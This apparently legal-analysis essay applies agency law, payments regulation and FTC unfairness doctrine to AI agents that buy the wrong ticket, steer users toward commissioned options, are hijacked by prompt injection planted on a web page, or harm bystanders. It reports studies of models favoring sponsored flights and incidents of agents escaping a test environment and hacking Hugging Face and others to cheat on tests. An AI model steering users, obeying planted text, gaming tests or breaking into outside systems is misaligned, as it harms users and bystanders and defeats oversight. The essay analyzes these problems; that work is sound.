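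The user's best answer is that the provider is the real agent, because a company can consent, owe duties and pay compensation. The provider would reply that it only supplied a tool and that its terms say so. Lawyers have not resolved this. *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for retail banks, describes a debate at the group's symposium about whether agency law covers nonhuman agents at all. It adds that the answer could have "profound effects" on how companies build them.

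### Contracts that no person reads

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every state except New York has adopted, was written with simpler software in mind. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program that starts or answers a transaction without a person reviewing it, which easily includes an AI agent. Under Section 14, two such programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. The Lisbon user therefore cannot get out of the ticket purchase by proving that no person on either side reviewed it.

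The drafters' comments on the Act treat an electronic agent as a tool, and generally make the person who uses a tool responsible for the results. The drafters also anticipated that programs might one day act autonomously, and left courts to adapt the definition of an electronic agent if that happened.

Section 10 gives more protection to people who make mistakes. Suppose a shopper means to order one lamp but types "11", and the store's website charges the card without showing a confirmation page. The shopper can cancel if the site gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the error, but must report the error promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and not have benefited from them. A store cannot remove this right in its terms.

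Section 10 covers an error "made by the individual", but the agent chose the wrong week. Viewing agents as tools could help the user here, because if the agent's purchase counts as the user's own act, its mistake arguably counts as the user's own mistake. The bigger obstacle is that the airline offered a chance to correct the error. Airline websites normally show the dates on a review page before payment, and the agent clicked past it. Even if the user won on this point, Section 10 would only undo the contract with the airline and would not give the user a claim against the provider.

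### Whether the bank must return the money

The user's right to a refund from a bank depends on the kind of card. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, which federal regulators implement through Regulation E, covers debit cards and bank transfers. It limits a consumer's losses from an "unauthorized" transfer, meaning one that another person makes without actual authority and that brings the consumer no benefit. Benton (2025), in *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*, sets out the limits that apply after the loss or theft of a card:

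| When the consumer tells the bank | The most the consumer can lose |
|---|---|
| Within two business days of learning of the loss or theft | $50 |
| Later, but within 60 days after the bank sends a statement showing the first unauthorized transfer | $500 |
| After those 60 days | No limit on transfers between the end of that period and the report |

If nobody lost or stole the card, a consumer who reports the transfer within the 60 days owes nothing. Carelessness does not raise these limits, even if the consumer wrote the PIN on the card.

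Under Regulation E, a consumer who voluntarily gives someone a debit card generally has to pay for whatever that person does with it, even if the person exceeds the instructions, until the consumer tells the bank to stop allowing that person's transfers. If you lend a co-worker your card to buy lunch and the co-worker buys a television, the bank does not have to refund you. The rule protects someone who carelessly exposes a PIN to a thief better than someone who carefully chooses an agent and gives it a card. An unfairness case would instead depend on whether each of them could reasonably have avoided the loss.

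If a court applied the co-worker rule to software, the user in outcome (a) would bear the full cost of a $300 ticket. The law firm Goodwin thinks courts should expect that result. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), published by the firm, describes a transfer as presumptively authorized once a consumer supplies credentials, even if the agent exceeds what the consumer intended. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy institute, sees "no clear framework" for cases where an agent orders the wrong item. The bankers' white paper says only that consumers "may be liable", and notes that most regulators had issued no specific guidance by January 2026.

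Goodwin's reading seems more likely to prevail for a card the user supplied. Regulation E refers to another "person", and software is not one. A court could treat the payment as the user's own act, or the provider as the person the user gave the card to. Either way, the bank would probably not have to refund the payment. The second card number is harder, because the user never gave it to anyone for payments. The CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* treat transfers made with stolen or fraudulently obtained login credentials as unauthorized, but an agent that comes across a card number while searching email has not clearly stolen it.

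The user might instead call the ticket an error. Dickinson Bradshaw (2026), another law firm, points out that Regulation E also covers "incorrect" transfers. That word better describes a bank moving the wrong amount than an agent paying the right amount for the wrong flight.

Credit card law leaves more room for argument. The Truth in Lending Act and Regulation Z cap a cardholder's losses from unauthorized charges at $50, and a charge counts as authorized if the person who made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. This brings in agency law, which is hard to apply to software. Cardholders can also dispute purchases that a seller did not deliver as agreed, but the airline delivered what the agent ordered. Riedl and Desai are more optimistic, and expect banks to reverse the payments for many mistaken purchases through chargebacks. That may work for a lamp that the buyer can return,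 but an airline can show that it sold the ticket on the terms displayed at checkout.

The bank must prove that a payment was authorized. This may be difficult, because a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper allowed (PYMNTS, *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions*, 2026). Some banks have tried to settle the matter themselves. In November 2026, Wells Fargo told customers that they are responsible for how their agents behave with their money (PYMNTS, *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents*, 2026). Benton's account suggests that such terms have limited effect, because a bank cannot use a contract to increase a customer's liability for an unauthorized transfer, though the terms may still influence what customers expect. By early December, regulators were reportedly examining whether banks' policies on agents were unfair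 (PYMNTS, *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies*, 2026).

### The wrong ticket under each rule

| Rule | What matters most in outcome (a) | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Agency law | Whether the airline reasonably believed the agent could buy | The user owes the airline |
| Electronic Transactions Act, Section 14 | Whether programs can form a contract without human review | The ticket contract is valid |
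| Electronic Transactions Act, Section 10 | Whether the airline's site offered a chance to correct the date | The user cannot cancel if there was a review page |
| Regulation E (debit card) | Whether the user supplied the card | Probably no refund, but unsettled |
| Regulation Z (credit card) | Whether the agent had actual, implied or apparent authority | Uncertain, with a weak case for a refund |
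| Section 5 unfairness | Whether users could reasonably avoid what the provider's practice caused | The FTC may have a case if the agent paid without asking |

Most of these rules reasonably favor the airline or the bank. Neither could have known that the user was busy that week, and sellers could not safely deal with agents if buyers could cancel whenever an agent disappointed them. The FTC's case would be against the provider, which decided whether the agent would show the user the ticket before paying. A court could therefore hold the user to the contract with the airline and still find the provider's practice unfair.

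The provider also has trouble making two of its best arguments together. It would argue that the user consented by authorizing the ticket purchase, and that the user could have repaired the harm afterwards by getting a refund from the bank. But under Regulation E, the bank generally owes that refund only if the purchase was unauthorized, so the first argument weakens the second.

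## Steered choices and hijacked agents

In outcomes (b) and (c), the user may never discover the harm, whereas a user who gets a ticket for the wrong week eventually will. The agent may book a pleasant hotel at too high a price, or send a passport scan to a stranger and then finish booking the trip. People have no reason to guard against something they cannot see, so the FTC could probably show most easily in these cases that users could not avoid the injury. It would have more trouble proving how much the steering cost users, or holding a provider responsible for what a criminal did.

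### Agents that favor whoever pays the provider

In March 2026, the UK regulator, the CMA, published a research paper, *Agentic AI and consumers*. One of the main risks it lists is that an agent may not be a "faithful servant" and might steer people toward products that earn more for a business but suit them less, perhaps at higher prices. The CMA thinks detailed personalization could make this harder to see, and that people who delegate for a long time may get worse at noticing when an agent's choices don't match their preferences. In its example of an agent that manages a person's shopping and subscriptions, the risks include "hidden incentives or biased recommendations". The CMA also expects agents to find better deals for people who have little time to shop around. The paper is a forecast and doesn't measure how often agents steer people.

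Several experiments do, and one closely resembles the Lisbon booking. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, had 23 models recommend flights for a booking company. Each model saw two flights, one of which cost nearly twice as much and came from an airline that paid the company a commission. The company's instructions encouraged the model to favor sponsoring airlines but did not require it. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83 percent of trials and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28 percent.

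The models also recommended the sponsored flight more often to richer customers, on average to 64 percent of users who seemed well off and 49 percent of those who did not. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated parts of the study and found a larger effect of wealth in an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Raising the company's commission from 1 to 20 percent changed the sponsored rate by at most 7 percentage points, but raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased it by about 80 points. An agent that can read a user's email could often estimate fairly accurately what the user can afford.

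A person in these tests could still have rejected the recommendations. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied whether people reject them. They asked 2,012 regular readers to choose an e-book using either a search page or a chatbot, and secretly marked a random fifth of the catalog as sponsored. Afterwards they asked participants whether the system had favored any books and, if so, which ones. The detection score is the average share of each participant's guesses that were right, with a zero for anyone who noticed no favoritism.

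| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page ranked them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first, in neutral language | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade people to choose them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot did the same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade people without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

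The labels made no statistically significant difference to what people chose, which is evidence against disclosure as a solution. Another result could make it harder for the FTC to prove injury. When Salvi and colleagues offered a dollar in exchange for the book, people the chatbot had persuaded kept their books about as often as everyone else. After they learned about the sponsorship, the share who kept their books was only about 5 percentage points lower. Many people probably liked the books they had been steered toward, and a steered choice is not an injury if the buyer is just as happy with it. The FTC would find it easier to prove an injury where the agent paid more for an equivalent room.

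An agent can also steer people through the questions it asks. In a simulation of 40 shopping decisions, *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) compared neutral questions about the shopper's preferences with questions slanted toward a sponsored product. The slanted questions raised the share of decisions ending in the sponsored product from 40 to 70 percent. They left the simulated shopper worse off in 12 cases and better off in none. A real user would have answered honestly and seen a recommendation that fit the answers, so an approval prompt at the end might not help.

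### Listings written for agents

Sellers can also steer an agent's choices without the provider's involvement. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online store that displayed eight products in two rows. They randomly shuffled the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels and recorded what three models bought.

Moving a product from the bottom right corner of the page to the middle of the top row made Claude Sonnet 4 about five times as likely to buy it. GPT-4.1 preferred the first column instead, and an update to Gemini 2.5 Flash switched its preference from the bottom row to the top. Telling the models to ignore position did little to change this. A "Sponsored" label reduced a product's chances of being bought from 10 percent to between 8 and 9 percent, whereas an "Overall Pick" label from the store raised them to between 20 and 43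 percent.

The researchers then had another model rewrite one product's description to appeal to the buying agent, without inventing any features. The product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the agent. Three-quarters of the rewrites made no significant difference, but the most successful one added nearly 24 points.

In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured this kind of influence in money. They showed models two closely matched products and added one sentence to the description of one of them, such as "Chosen by over 1,000 customers." They then raised that product's price until the models chose it only half the time. That price increase is what the sentence was worth to the seller. At equal prices, six of the sentences each led models to choose the product at least 95 percent of the time, but their worth ranged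 from 1.6 to 21.4 percent of the price. If the strongest sentence worked equally well on hotel rooms, a hotel could charge about $121 for a $100 room and still get half the bookings from agents comparing it with a similar $100 room.

Most of the models in that study were old by late 2026, and the products were headphones and coffee machines. A model that pays more for a popular product isn't necessarily making a mistake, since popularity can be a sign of quality. But the user in outcome (b) wouldn't see the sentence or the cheaper room.

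The FTC would have a weaker case against a provider whose agent was swayed by a seller's wording than against a provider that took commissions. The first provider earned nothing from the seller, and its only questionable conduct was offering an agent that sellers could influence. If the seller's claim was false, the seller is the more obvious target.

### What a small overcharge adds up to

Suppose steering raises the prices a user pays by 3 percent, and the user spends $2,000 a year through the agent:

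- Each user loses 3% × $2,000 = $60 a year.
- Across 10 million users, the loss is $60 × 10 million = $600 million a year.

The 3 percent overcharge is only an illustration, since no study has measured one in a real booking agent. If real agents did overcharge by that much, the injury would almost certainly be substantial, because small losses to many people can count as substantial injury and Orkin's customers each lost far less.

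The FTC would have to show what users would have paid if the agent had not steered them. A single user can't know this, but the FTC could find out with a test similar to Wu and colleagues', giving the same agent many identical trip requests with and without the instruction to favor sponsors. The provider's records of commissions and rejected options might be even better evidence.

A provider might reply that its users are still better off with the agent than without it. Suppose an honest agent would save a user $100 a year compared with booking by hand, and the steered agent saves $40. The steering costs the user $60 a year, and that is the injury if the FTC describes the practice as steering purchases toward sponsors. The provider could still argue that commissions pay for a free service, but that argument concerns the benefits of the practice, not whether users could avoid the loss.

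### The FTC's proposed statement on hidden objectives

On July 1, 2026, the FTC issued a *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). It concerns companies that steer their AI systems "away from the objectives set by or reasonably expected by users", as quoted in Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*. The commissioners were mainly thinking of politics. President Trump had ordered the agency to write the statement, and in its announcement the FTC referred to "undisclosed ideological objectives" and criticized a Colorado AI law. But a hidden preference for hotels that pay commissions fits the same description. Inside Privacy's *FTC seeks comment on proposed policy statement addressing AI accuracy* (2026) also describes the test as whether a system pursues undisclosed objectives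 that differ from what users reasonably expect.

The proposal relies on deception, not unfairness. The FTC reasons that AI companies have told customers, explicitly or by implication, that their systems try to produce the best output possible. A company that secretly gives its system another goal makes that claim untrue, and the FTC would not need to consider avoidability. The FTC (2016) had already applied its deception test to a similar practice, advertisements that look like independent content.

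Under the FTC's proposal, a company could avoid deceiving users by making clear that it was putting other objectives ahead of the ones they asked for. A sentence in the terms of service would not be enough. The proposal also distinguishes deliberate steering from errors caused by the limits of the technology, so it would cover the commissions in outcome (b) but not an honest mistake about dates in outcome (a).

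*Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (2026), by a former director of the FTC's policy planning office, discusses unfairness in the most detail. Sayyed notes with approval that the proposal takes no position on unfairness. In his view, an answer that a consumer finds politically disagreeable is not a substantial injury. He also doubts the deception theory, because he considers slogans such as "Like an expert in your pocket" to be sales talk that nobody takes literally. He would limit the theory to claims that the FTC can check, such as a claim that a system followed a stated constraint.

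His objections are much weaker in the Lisbon case. An overcharge is a loss of money, and the FTC can compare prices more easily than it can decide whether an answer is biased. But the instruction to find a "cheap" week is vaguer than a price limit, so the provider could argue that a moderately priced hotel satisfied it.

EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) urge the FTC to withdraw the proposal, mainly because the privacy group thinks the agency is trying to override state laws. EPIC also argues that discriminatory AI is itself unfair, since people applying for jobs or housing usually can't choose which technology screens them. The Lisbon user did choose the agent, but without knowing that it worked partly for hotels.

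The FTC does not appear to have adopted the statement. Digital Policy Alert's *Policy statement addressing suppression of accuracy in artificial intelligence systems* (2026) lists no step after public comments closed on July 31 and the agency began processing them. Even a final version would only explain how the FTC reads the law and would not bind the courts.

### Whether users could protect themselves by switching

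If the FTC challenged steering as an unfair practice, the provider would argue that unhappy users could switch to another agent. Sayyed accepts that competition can make an injury avoidable when people have adequate information, but adds that alternatives alone are not enough if the practice is "undisclosed and difficult to detect". This seems right, and it matches the reasoning in *American Financial Services*, where borrowers could not realistically shop for better loan clauses.

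A suspicious user could give the same trip to two agents and compare the results, but a difference would prove little. In the mock store, Allouah and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 chose one fitness watch 45 percent of the time while two other models chose it about 25 percent of the time, even though nobody had paid to promote it. Hotel prices also change between searches. The user would have to repeat the comparison many times to distinguish steering from ordinary variation, which is a lot of work to avoid losing $60 a year.

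Even users who learn about the steering may find it hard to leave. The CMA warns in *Agentic AI and consumers* that people may be unable to move their data, preferences or an agent's "memory" to a competitor. Paying for an ad-free plan might be easier than switching. But according to *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), improving the free plan can reduce what people will pay to avoid ads, so a provider may have a reason not to improve it. An ad-free plan also helps only if it excludes commissions as well as visible ads.

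The provider's best argument comes from Maier and colleagues, who tested short requests that users could add to their instructions. One asked the model to list every flight in a neutral table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one. With this request, sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9 to 1.0 percent across ten open-weight models, and from 53 percent to zero across two OpenAI models. The precaution is free and takes a few seconds, so it is practicable.

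But users, like the farmers in *International Harvester*, also need a reason to take the precaution. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the request works only if the user knows to write it. If the provider told users during setup that it earns commissions and offered a button to make the agent ignore them, a user who chose not to use it would have a much weaker claim. If the provider said nothing, it could hardly blame users for failing to counteract an incentive it had hidden.

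### How often prompt injection works

In outcome (c), the passport scan, a criminal planted text on a hotel's web page to take control of the agent. Models cannot always distinguish such text from the user's instructions, and it may be invisible to a person looking at the page. Providers train models to ignore planted instructions, scan incoming pages for them and restrict what an agent can do after reading untrusted material. These defenses reduce the risk but do not eliminate it.

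In August 2025, Anthropic published results from 123 test cases of attacks on its browser agent, Claude for Chrome. The attacks succeeded 23.6 percent of the time without added safeguards and 11.2 percent with them. In November 2025, it reported a rate of about 1 percent for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, against an attacker that could adapt and make 100 attempts at each scenario, and still described this as a meaningful risk. Zou, Lin and colleagues ran a public contest in which people made 1.8 million attempts to manipulate 22 agents (*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, 2025). More than 60,000 attempts, or about 3 percent, made an agent break its rules.

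These rates are not directly comparable, because they depend on the attackers' skill and number of attempts. They also date from 2025, so they may overstate the risk with the newest models. But a low rate can still produce many victims. If planted text works on 1 percent of agents and 50,000 agents read the page, about 500 users will lose a document.

### Hackers in a hotel company's computers

The leading case on whether a company can blame a criminal is *FTC v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015), from the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit. Hackers broke into the hotel company's systems three times in 2008 and 2009. The FTC alleged that they stole payment card data from more than 619,000 guests, leading to at least $10.6 million in fraudulent charges. It also alleged that Wyndham let hotels store card numbers in readable text, allowed easily guessed passwords and failed to use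 firewalls at critical points in its network.

Wyndham argued that a business does not treat its customers unfairly when criminals have victimized the business itself. Judge Ambro, writing for the court, rejected this argument. Section 5(n) covers conduct that is "likely to cause" injury, so a company can be responsible for foreseeable harm even if someone else caused it more directly. *Neovi* had reached a similar conclusion about fraudulent checks. Wyndham also warned that the FTC's theory would let the agency sue supermarkets for being sloppy about sweeping up banana peels. Ambro replied that a supermarket would hardly deserve immunity if its banana peels had made 619,000 customers fall.

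Wyndham also objected that the FTC had never told companies what security the law required. Ambro held that the statute itself gave enough notice, because it requires comparing the likely harm to consumers with the cost of better security. After the first two break-ins, Wyndham could hardly have been surprised that a court might find its security inadequate. *LabMD*, a later case, concerns how specific the FTC must be when it orders a company to improve its security.

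The court said less about whether guests could have protected themselves. The FTC argued that guests could not reasonably have avoided the injury by choosing another hotel chain, because Wyndham's privacy policy had overstated its security. Wyndham did not dispute this, and Ambro found the inference plausible. He was deciding only whether the case could continue, so he assumed the FTC's allegations were true. The parties settled in December 2015 without a trial.

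### The passport scan, with and without a warning

After *Wyndham*, the provider in outcome (c) can't escape responsibility just by blaming the stranger who planted the text. Prompt injection is a well-known risk, so the theft of a document is foreseeable even if the particular web page isn't. The user had no practical way to inspect the page for hidden instructions, just as Wyndham's guests could not inspect its network. The user could have prevented the theft by refusing the agent access to email, but the agent needed the email to find out when the user was free. The user also can't undo the disclosure.

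The provider has a better defense than Wyndham had. Passwords and firewalls were ordinary precautions in 2008, whereas no company has found a complete defense against prompt injection. A provider that tested its agent carefully and used several safeguards could argue that it acted reasonably. That argument would be much weaker if the agent could send passport scans to an unknown address without an approval prompt, since adding one would be cheap. The FTC would also have to prove a substantial injury, which is easier if thieves use the scans for fraud.

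A warning could change the result. Suppose the provider says during setup, "Web pages can trick this agent into sending your private files to strangers", and offers a mode in which the agent sees the user's calendar but not the email, and can still plan the trip. A user who ignores the warning and gives the agent full access to email would probably lose on the "not reasonably avoidable" test. The provider would also have avoided Wyndham's mistake of making its security sound better than it was. The warning would help the provider less if the only alternative were not to use the agent.

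A user has a very weak case if they click yes on this warning just before the agent sends the scan: "A web page, not you, asked for this. Send your passport to an address that does not belong to the hotel?" But the software would have to produce that message independently of the model, because a hijacked agent might describe the same action as "completing hotel registration". Hotels often ask guests for passport details, so a vaguer prompt would look routine.

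In an FTC case, how most users responded to a warning would matter more than what one careless user did. If most people stopped when they saw the warning, the few who continued could have avoided the injury. The FTC could argue that the warning was not a practicable safeguard if almost everyone clicked through, as most of Anthropic's testers did when the company showed them a dangerous command. That argument would be weaker for a single, specific warning than for the fiftieth prompt in a long session.

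## Harm to people who never used the agent

In outcome (d), the agent's repeated searches disable a small hotel's booking system. Warnings, settings and approval prompts could not have helped the hotel, because only the user saw them. A provider accused of harming a bystander would therefore argue less about avoidability and more about whether the victim is a consumer, whether the provider's practice caused the injury, and whether the injury was likely.

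### Whose choices count

Under Section 5(n), the test is whether "consumers themselves" could reasonably have avoided the harm, though people often shorten this to whether users could have. The difference doesn't matter for the wrong ticket, where the user is the consumer who loses money, but it can decide a case about a bystander. Suppose the provider warns users that the agent can overload small websites, and offers a setting that slows it down. Users could then prevent the hotel's loss in a few seconds, but the hotel still couldn't prevent it. "Themselves" most naturally refers to the people who suffer the injury, so a user's failure to change the setting would not make the hotel's loss reasonably avoidable.

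*Neovi* supports this reading. The judges asked what the victims could have done, though many of them had never used the check-writing site. Asking whether the site's users could have avoided the injury would have made no sense, because those users included the thieves. In *FTC v. Accusearch* (2009), the Tenth Circuit upheld a ruling that the company acted unfairly by selling private telephone records through its website, although the people whose records it sold were not its customers.

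Selbst and Barocas (2023), in *Unfair Artificial Intelligence*, apply similar reasoning to people affected by the decisions of someone else's AI. Someone applying for a loan often doesn't know that the lender uses AI, can't inspect it, and can't choose a different system without giving up the loan. Selbst and Barocas argue that the FTC can therefore treat discriminatory AI as unfair, and that it can act against the vendor that sold the system as well as the business that used it. The hotel has an even stronger argument than the borrower that it couldn't reasonably avoid the harm, since the borrower at least decided to apply. But the hotel may not count as a consumer, as the borrower plainly does.

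### What agents did to outsiders in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Outside researchers later found that OpenAI agents had taken over a German wiki and the coding platform RubyGems in May to share test answers, according to *MIT Technology Review Examines Legal Gaps After AI Agent Cyberattacks* (2026). Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude broke into other organizations' systems during cybersecurity exercises, and Google confirmed that Gemini had hacked other companies.

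In June, an OpenAI agent also breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that the government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

Hugging Face had no say in OpenAI's test, and no consumer gave the agents their task, so it makes little sense to ask whether users could have avoided the intrusion. OpenAI could argue that Hugging Face should have had better security, but that would be awkward coming from the company whose agents broke in.

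Criminal law is a poor fit for these events. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, explains that prosecutors using the main federal hacking law must prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorized. Nobody at the companies had told the agents to break in. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing that the reports on OpenAI's incidents would read like a confession if "AI agent" were changed to "OpenAI employee". The comparison shows how serious the conduct was, but also where the legal gap lies, since software, unlike an employee, can't have criminal intent.

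The *Orkin* court held that unfairness does not require intent. That may help explain why some of the people Johnson interviewed suggested the FTC could treat unauthorized hacks by agents as an unfair or deceptive practice. The White House also wants lawsuits under existing law instead of new rules, though experts doubt that existing law covers rogue agents (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Hugging Face has chosen not to sue.

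### The FTC investigation

CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the FTC opened its investigation in the summer and confirmed it on September 30. Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers* calls the investigation the first official US enforcement action to examine rogue AI agents. A senior official said Ferguson was already worried about the companies before the attack on Hugging Face made the matter more urgent. The agency also planned to seek information from METR, a research group that Anthropic and OpenAI have used to investigate incidents independently.

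On October 14, the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, reports that each demand is more than 50 pages long and covers documents on security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials, and privacy policies. Stanciuc (2026), in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*, reports that OpenAI promised to "engage constructively".

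On October 26, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, the latest reported step in its investigation. Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, adds that people at other AI companies received similar demands, though the agency did not name them. Anthropic has said the investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to the design of its models.

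None of these steps is a finding that anyone acted unfairly. The FTC uses such demands to gather evidence before deciding whether to sue. Its interest in marketing materials and privacy policies suggests it is considering deception too. A deception case might work for customers who relied on a promise about safety, but it is a poor fit for bystanders such as Hugging Face, which did not lose anything by believing an advertisement.

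### Whether the victim is a consumer

A business can be a consumer. In *FTC v. IFC Credit Corp.* (2008), a finance company had tried to collect on equipment leases. The FTC alleged that another company had used fraud to sell the leases to small businesses and nonprofit organizations. The finance company argued that such organizations were not consumers, but a federal trial court in Illinois disagreed and let the case continue. The FTC has since sued companies that advance cash to small businesses.

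But those businesses were customers, whereas the hotel bought nothing from the provider. Section 5(n) also mentions only consumers. The FTC could call the hotel a consumer of the booking software that failed, but this seems strained because someone else sold that software. The FTC would have a stronger case if it found individuals who lost money because of the failure, such as a family that had to pay more elsewhere after its reservation disappeared.

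The same approach might work for the intrusions. A court might hesitate to call Hugging Face, a technology company, a consumer of anything OpenAI did. Individual developers with accounts there fit the statute more easily, if the intrusion exposed their data or interrupted their work. Australian patients are individuals too, and living abroad would not necessarily exclude them. Since 2006, Section 5 has covered some harm to people in other countries if important parts of the conduct took place in the United States. The FTC would still need to show substantial injury, which is hard if the direct effects were minor.

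The current chairman may prefer a narrower reading. In a speech to foreign consumer protection officials, Ferguson (2024) said the agency should protect people "in their capacity as consumers—not in every aspect of their lives". He would limit deception and unfairness to commercial settings. Suppose the Lisbon user's email also contains a friend's passport scan, and the hijacked agent in outcome (c) sends that scan to the stranger too. A commercial product would then have harmed the friend, who wasn't buying anything.

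*Neovi* and *Accusearch* suggest that the test can cover people who never used the agent, since the victims in both cases had bought nothing from the defendant. But those victims were customers of a bank or telephone company whose records the defendant misused. The user's friend has no such connection, so a court would have to extend these cases slightly. It probably should, because identity theft harms the friend as much as the user.

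### A writing tool that could produce fake reviews

A provider contesting causation would probably begin with the FTC's treatment of Rytr. The company sold a package of 43 AI writing tools, one of which drafted reviews and testimonials from a few keywords. In 2024, the FTC alleged that 24 subscribers had each generated more than 10,000 draft reviews. It charged Rytr with unfairness, and with deception for giving subscribers the means to deceive. Rytr agreed to stop offering the feature, and the order became final that December.

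*Rytr* was a bystander case because the people at risk were shoppers who might read fake reviews, not Rytr's subscribers. As expected in such a case, neither of the two dissenting commissioners argued that shoppers could have protected themselves.

In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2024), which Ferguson joined, Holyoak challenged the FTC's assessment of injury and benefits in its unfairness charge against Rytr. She considered the injury speculative because the FTC had not identified any Rytr draft that anyone had posted. She also thought the agency had ignored honest customers, who might write more reviews if software helped them start. In a footnote, she stressed that "users, not Rytr" chose the tone of a review and decided whether to revise or post it.

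Ferguson (2024) addressed the deception charge in a separate opinion, *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*. He objected that the agency's theory would also cover pencils, printers and word processors, since people can use all of them to deceive. He accepted that a supplier could be liable for a product with lawful uses, but only if it "knows, or has reason to know" that the customer will use it to break the law. One of his examples was a clockmaker that licensed its famous trademark to another company, knew the company was using it to mislead buyers, and did nothing.

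In December 2025, with Ferguson as chairman, the FTC voted 2–0 to set the order aside. It said that the facts in its own complaint did not support a violation and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation. Its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* begins with President Trump's policy of removing barriers to American leadership in AI, so the withdrawal reflects a change of policy as well as a legal judgment.

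Lawyers quoted by CFO Dive concluded that AI companies would get "a relatively longer leash" where the harm was speculative or depended on misuse by others. Fox Rothschild's *FTC dismissal of settlement with AI company signals shift in enforcement focus* (2026) similarly describes the FTC as shifting its focus from technology that people could use for fake reviews to the people who publish them.

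### Whether Ferguson's two positions fit together

Nine months later, Ferguson sounded much less forgiving. In an interview at a Reuters event on September 25, 2026, he suggested that developers should be liable if they instruct agents in cybersecurity tests and the tests lead to hacks. Zweifel-Keegan reports that he also thought companies were describing agents as if they were people to avoid liability.

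The two positions are consistent up to a point, since in both Ferguson treats AI as a tool and looks for whoever is directing it. Rytr's subscribers directed the writing tool, and the developers directed the agents in their own tests. But his September argument assumes that the tool did what someone told it to. OpenAI told its agents to take a test, and they broke into another company. If responsibility depended only on who gave the instruction, the Lisbon provider could also easily avoid it.

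A better distinction is whether a person chose the harmful act. Rytr's software only drafted reviews, and a subscriber had to choose to post a fake one before it could mislead anyone. When an agent exceeds its instructions, no person makes that choice. The user wanted a cheap trip and the developer wanted a test result, but the agent took a harmful step to get there. The provider decides how much the agent can do without asking, so it has the most control over that step. A shopper deceived by a fake review can also blame whoever posted it, but perhaps nobody is responsible for what the agent did to the hotel if the provider isn't.

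This distinction fits Ferguson's dissent, in which he wanted proof of knowledge so that suppliers would not be liable for "the subsequent acts of independent third parties". An agent is not a third party, and some legislatures have barred companies from blaming their AI's autonomy. Even if a person misused the agent, the provider could still be liable under *Neovi*.

A court might still ask whether the provider could have predicted the harm. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer whom Johnson interviewed about the hacking law, thinks only the company involved in the first incident could say it didn't know that agents might do this. That seems right for companies that test agents' hacking skills, but less convincing for a travel company, because one agent's break-in at Hugging Face is little evidence of whether another will overload a hotel's website. The travel company would need its own warning signs,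 such as complaints from hotels.

### How likely the injury has to be

If a practice has already caused a substantial injury, the FTC does not have to prove that the injury was likely. It has to rely on "likely to cause" when it wants to act before anyone is hurt, or when an agent has entered a system but nobody can yet show a loss.

In the litigation over LabMD, a medical testing company, the FTC and the Eleventh Circuit disagreed about what "likely" means. A file containing information on about 9,300 patients had been available on a file-sharing network, but the FTC could not point to any patient whose identity had been stolen. The FTC held in 2016 that a low probability can be enough if the possible injury is large. When the Eleventh Circuit suspended the FTC's order later that year, it doubted that "likely" could include something with a low likelihood.

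For agents, a lot depends on whether a court looks at one task or at the whole practice. Suppose that each task has a one-in-a-million chance of seriously harming a bystander:

- Over one task, the chance of harm is 0.0001 percent, which nobody would call likely.
- Over 10 million independent tasks, the provider should expect about 10 incidents, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000,000, or more than 99.99 percent.

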